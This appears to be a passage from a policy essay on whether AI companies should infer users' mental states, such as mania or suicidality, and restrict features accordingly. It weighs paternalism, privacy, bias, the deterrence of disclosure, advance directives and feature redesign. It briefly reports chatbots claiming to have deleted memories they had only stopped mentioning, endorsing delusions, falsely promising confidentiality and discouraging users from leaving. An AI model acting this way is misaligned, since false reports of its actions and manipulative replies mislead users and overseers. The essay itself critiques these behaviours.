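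A soft paternalist would allow the agent to briefly hold the woman's order for flights to Tokyo and ask her a question. If she is well and going to a wedding, the hold barely inconveniences her. If she is manic, she may answer just as confidently, and the agent must again rely on its detector to judge whether her choice is voluntary. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe distinguishes judgements that are mistaken by standards within the person's own outlook from those that are mistaken only by someone else's. If the woman regards her investor meetings as a symptom whenever she is well, holding the order serves her own values. This would not justify a company in removing a chatbot only because it thinks the chatbot is a poor substitute for a husband.

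Neither kind of paternalism explains what the company owes to people it flags by mistake. A healthy woman whose order the agent blocks is acting voluntarily, and the block doesn't protect her from anything. The company restricts her because it can't tell her apart from someone the block would protect.

The best defence of mistaken interventions is that people would agree beforehand to risk them. The encyclopedia gives the example that, since we know we are prone to depression, we might all agree to short interventions to check whether a suicidal person is depressed. Similarly, we might accept a small chance of a mistaken hold in return for protection if we became ill. This would justify brief, correctable steps, but hardly a permanent restriction with no appeal. Followers of Immanuel Kant often reject even brief steps because they believe we must always respect an adult's right to decide.

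### Privacy, consent and unequal treatment

A company has to examine all its users to notice that one is unwell. Daly (2026) makes this objection to rules for children in *The Youth AI Privacy Act's Privacy Paradox*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, arguing that a bill meant to protect young people's privacy would require companies to collect more data. People who use companion apps may find this more intrusive than other users do. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026) found that age checks can feel like an intrusion in a space that users regard as intimate.

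Consent is the usual remedy, but people can't easily consent to an inference they don't expect. Someone who lets a company store a chat about insomnia hasn't obviously agreed to let it infer their psychiatric history. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* therefore recommends explaining the risks as the conversation becomes more sensitive, instead of once at the start. *Advancing a Consent-Forward Paradigm for Digital Mental Health Data* (2024) suggests that a service should collect no data from someone in distress who hasn't left instructions. That respects privacy, but it would leave most people in a first crisis without any protection that depends on their data.

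The company may also use the inference for commercial purposes. Bogen, who used to work on AI policy at Meta, warns in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* that AI companies will face strong commercial pressure to exploit what they know about users. In her introduction to the essay, Helen Toner recalls that Facebook identified moments when users felt worthless and sold that information to advertisers, so that a teenage girl who deleted a selfie might see ads for beauty products. A detector built to protect lonely people could also be used to sell them things. Bogen also reports that chatbots sometimes claimed to have deleted a memory when they had only stopped mentioning it.

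A law could forbid companies from using a safety inference for anything but safety, and a company could store the inference separately and for a limited time, as OpenAI does with its safety summaries. But outsiders would need to be able to check that companies follow these limits, because users can't.

Mistakes and intrusions also affect some groups more than others. *Hidden Harms* (2022), from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American non-profit where Bogen now works, examines software that monitors what school pupils do online. It reports that monitoring revealed some LGBTQ+ pupils' sexual orientation or gender identity without their consent. LGBTQ+ pupils were also more likely than their peers to say they had faced discipline or contact with the police over a suspected crime. Treating people differently can be fair if it reflects a real difference in need. To show that it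 does, a company would have to publish its detector's errors for each group and let people appeal.

### Whether monitoring makes people hide their distress

A detector can also change what people are willing to say. Knorr and Ammerman's participants knew that a high rating would lead to a phone call. Of the 81 who remembered having suicidal thoughts during a survey, 59% said they had understated or hidden them at least once, and 32% more than once. Among those who had considered understating or hiding them, 70% to 80% said they didn't want a researcher to contact them. About half of this group feared that emergency services would come to check on them, and about a third feared being hospitalized against their will.

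These fears persisted even though the researchers had explained that survey answers alone could not trigger a visit from the emergency services. None of the 78 check-ins led the researchers to call the police or arrange a hospital stay. The study had no comparison group without phone calls, so we can't tell how many people would have hidden their thoughts anyway. But the reasons people gave make it likely that the calls deterred some of them from reporting their thoughts. A few others said that knowing someone would call made them more comfortable.

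Other evidence fits this. CDT reports that about half of pupils don't feel comfortable expressing their true thoughts online when they know their school is monitoring them. In *Non-disclosing youth*, about a quarter of participants worried that a mental health professional would not keep their suicidal thoughts confidential. *Hopeless but supported in that hopelessness* describes British patients who feared their family doctor would tell relatives without permission. One left the appointment afraid the doctor would phone her parents.

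People may confide in a chatbot because it doesn't do these things. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) surveyed people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis, and 33% said they feared human judgement. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 21% said they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One of them cares for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, who would be alone if she went into hospital.

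Participants in that survey also ranked possible replies to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. Those with no recent suicidal thoughts clearly preferred replies that gave crisis resources or passed the conversation to a human. This preference almost disappeared among those with two or more signs of high risk, who are the people an alert is meant to protect.

Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that 59% of vulnerable users learn to hide their state completely. The better detector's sensitivity then falls from 80% to 33%, and the average effect falls from +0.755 to about +0.52. That is still better than leaving the feature on for everyone, which would become the better policy only if about three quarters of vulnerable users hid their state. But the calculation covers only the feature's effect. It leaves out the help that someone who hides suicidal thoughts from the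 assistant might have gotten from an honest conversation.

Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide at 29 after months of telling a ChatGPT persona called Harry about thoughts she kept from her therapist, parents and best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). An alert might have reached her family in time, but if she had expected one, she might not have told ChatGPT either.

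A company can reduce this deterrent by sending alerts only after a person has reviewed the case and by explaining exactly what triggers them. *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* quotes a student who hesitated to be honest with a new counsellor because she didn't know the reporting laws where she was studying. Clear rules would at least let people like her decide what to say, though they would also show anyone determined to avoid an alert how to do so.

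### A cautious default, or a declared status

A company can avoid guessing a user's state by giving everyone the same protection. Koh (2026) reports in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* that Zhang Renwen of Nanyang Technological University proposes making the safety filters designed for young people standard for all users. *WildSEEK* (2026) similarly checks whether answers would be safe for children, elderly people, people with mental illness and people in financial difficulty when the model knows nothing about the user beyond the question.

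Giving everyone the same protection works well when it barely inconveniences the people who don't need it. A rich investor can read a one-sentence warning about losing money in a few seconds, and the same warning may keep a poor investor from losing the rent money. It works badly when the protection removes something other people want, since switching off our example feature for everyone gives up the whole +0.45. The company could let adults opt out of the protection, but the people most attached to a feature may be the first to do so, and some of them will be people the feature harms.

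Safety rules based on what users declare can restrict a feature for some people and keep it for everyone else. Self-declaration suits age, which parents or documents can confirm. Koh quotes another Singapore academic, Lim Sun Sun, who wants mandatory age checks for chatbots. Self-declaration suits mental health less well, because people would have to tell a company their diagnosis, possibly for worse service, and those who don't know they are ill have nothing to declare. *Delusions by design?* proposes a more useful kind of declaration for people with psychosis. They would give the assistant personal instructions and a statement of what they want if they become unwell.

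### Rules that users set in advance

Many people with bipolar disorder support a much stronger form of this idea, in which doctors follow a patient's earlier statement even if the patient later objects. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a British survey about such statements. Of 932 respondents with the disorder, 77% thought they were a good idea and 10% did not. Among those who explained their support, 89% said illness distorts their thinking. Of the 65 who explained their opposition, 26 thought their judgement when unwell was still valid.

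Fewer than 6% of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, so supporters may be overrepresented. Still, these directives can lead to forced treatment, and people who accept that would presumably accept a three-day wait for flights.

When users set a rule in advance, a detector's flags are also more likely to be correct, because people who set one are more likely than average to need it. Suppose one in 20 of them is manic in a given week. If a detector had 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, 46% of its flags would be correct. Among all ChatGPT users, based on OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania, about 1% of its flags would be correct.

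Users can also choose the threshold. *Decision curve analysis revisited* notes that patients differ in how they weigh a missed case against a false alarm. A company therefore can't know a user's preference without asking. For example, one woman may want her sister to hear about every sleepless night, while another may want a call only if she starts spending her savings.

The weakness is that people have to set the rule before they need it. In a test for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened her first ChatGPT account and saw no mention of Trusted Contact, OpenAI's alert to a chosen friend or relative. When she asked about it, the voice assistant suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no figures. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, said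 it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency.

*The Agony of Opacity* (2025) similarly suggests that chatbots should invite every user to record what they would want in a crisis. It argues that asking everyone would also reduce the stigma, which seems right, since nobody would have to wonder why the assistant had asked them. Some people would still decline. Psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that those who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to sign up, partly because they believe they are a burden.

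### Reacting to the message instead of the person

For people who have set no rule, the assistant can respond to what they write now without deciding what kind of person they are. *Safety Nudges* (2026) uses a classifier instructed to flag a turn only if the conversation shows a concrete problem, not just because the turn mentions a sensitive topic. The problem can also be in the assistant's own reply, such as a false claim about what it can do. A novelist writing about suicide should therefore trigger fewer warnings, and a chatbot that endorses a delusion can trigger one whether or not the user is ill.

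This still involves inference, since "I haven't slept for four days and I have been chosen" is evidence about the writer. But the assistant responds by changing one reply, not by storing a label or removing a feature, so the effects of a mistake don't last as long.

The assistant can also check its guess by asking the user. Kaveladze and colleagues recommend that a chatbot ask directly about the danger when it notices signs of a crisis, and respond in proportion. More generally, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests that assistants make decisions jointly with users, which would make assistants less likely to impose choices that conflict with a user's own idea of what is good for them.

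What the assistant says next also seems to matter. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, people whose chatbot more often suggested professional or crisis support were no more likely to have contacted a professional. Those whose chatbot more often suggested a friend, relative or peer had higher odds of having contacted someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.0). This is only a correlation, and people with good friends may get that suggestion more often.

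An assistant that reacts only to single messages misses danger that is spread across many of them, as with the question about painkillers, so it needs a short-lived record for those cases. Another difficulty, raised by Kaveladze and colleagues, is that a chatbot that has played a zany alien friend for months can't easily become a crisis worker or handle a crisis in character.

### Redesigning the feature

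The remaining option is to change the feature so that it stops harming the vulnerable group. In our example, the better detector produced an average of +0.755. A redesigned feature that neither helped nor harmed vulnerable users would match that if it kept about 80% of its value for everyone else. It would not need a detector, user profiles or an appeals process, and users would have no reason to hide their state.

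Several changes described earlier seem likely to pass this test. An agent that archives emails instead of deleting them is nearly as useful. A memory that records "the user believes" before a user's opinions loses almost no usefulness. Removing replies that try to stop people from leaving takes nothing useful away from users.

Varadarajan and colleagues' results suggest further changes that could apply to every user. The three chatbot behaviours most strongly associated with reliance were acting like a human therapist, promising confidentiality and encouraging people to keep talking. A company could remove the false promise of confidentiality for everyone today. Participants also rated honesty about uncertainty and limitations as the most important of seven qualities and emotional warmth as the least, though they valued both highly. Making an assistant more honest would therefore give distressed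 people something they want, and the company wouldn't need to identify them first.

Constant availability is harder to redesign. A woman who wakes up frightened at 3 a.m. and a woman who is manic at 3 a.m. both want an answer, and an assistant can't be available to only one of them without telling them apart. If neither has set a rule, the assistant can answer both, avoid endorsing any grand plans, and ask how long they have been awake, which burdens the frightened woman very little.
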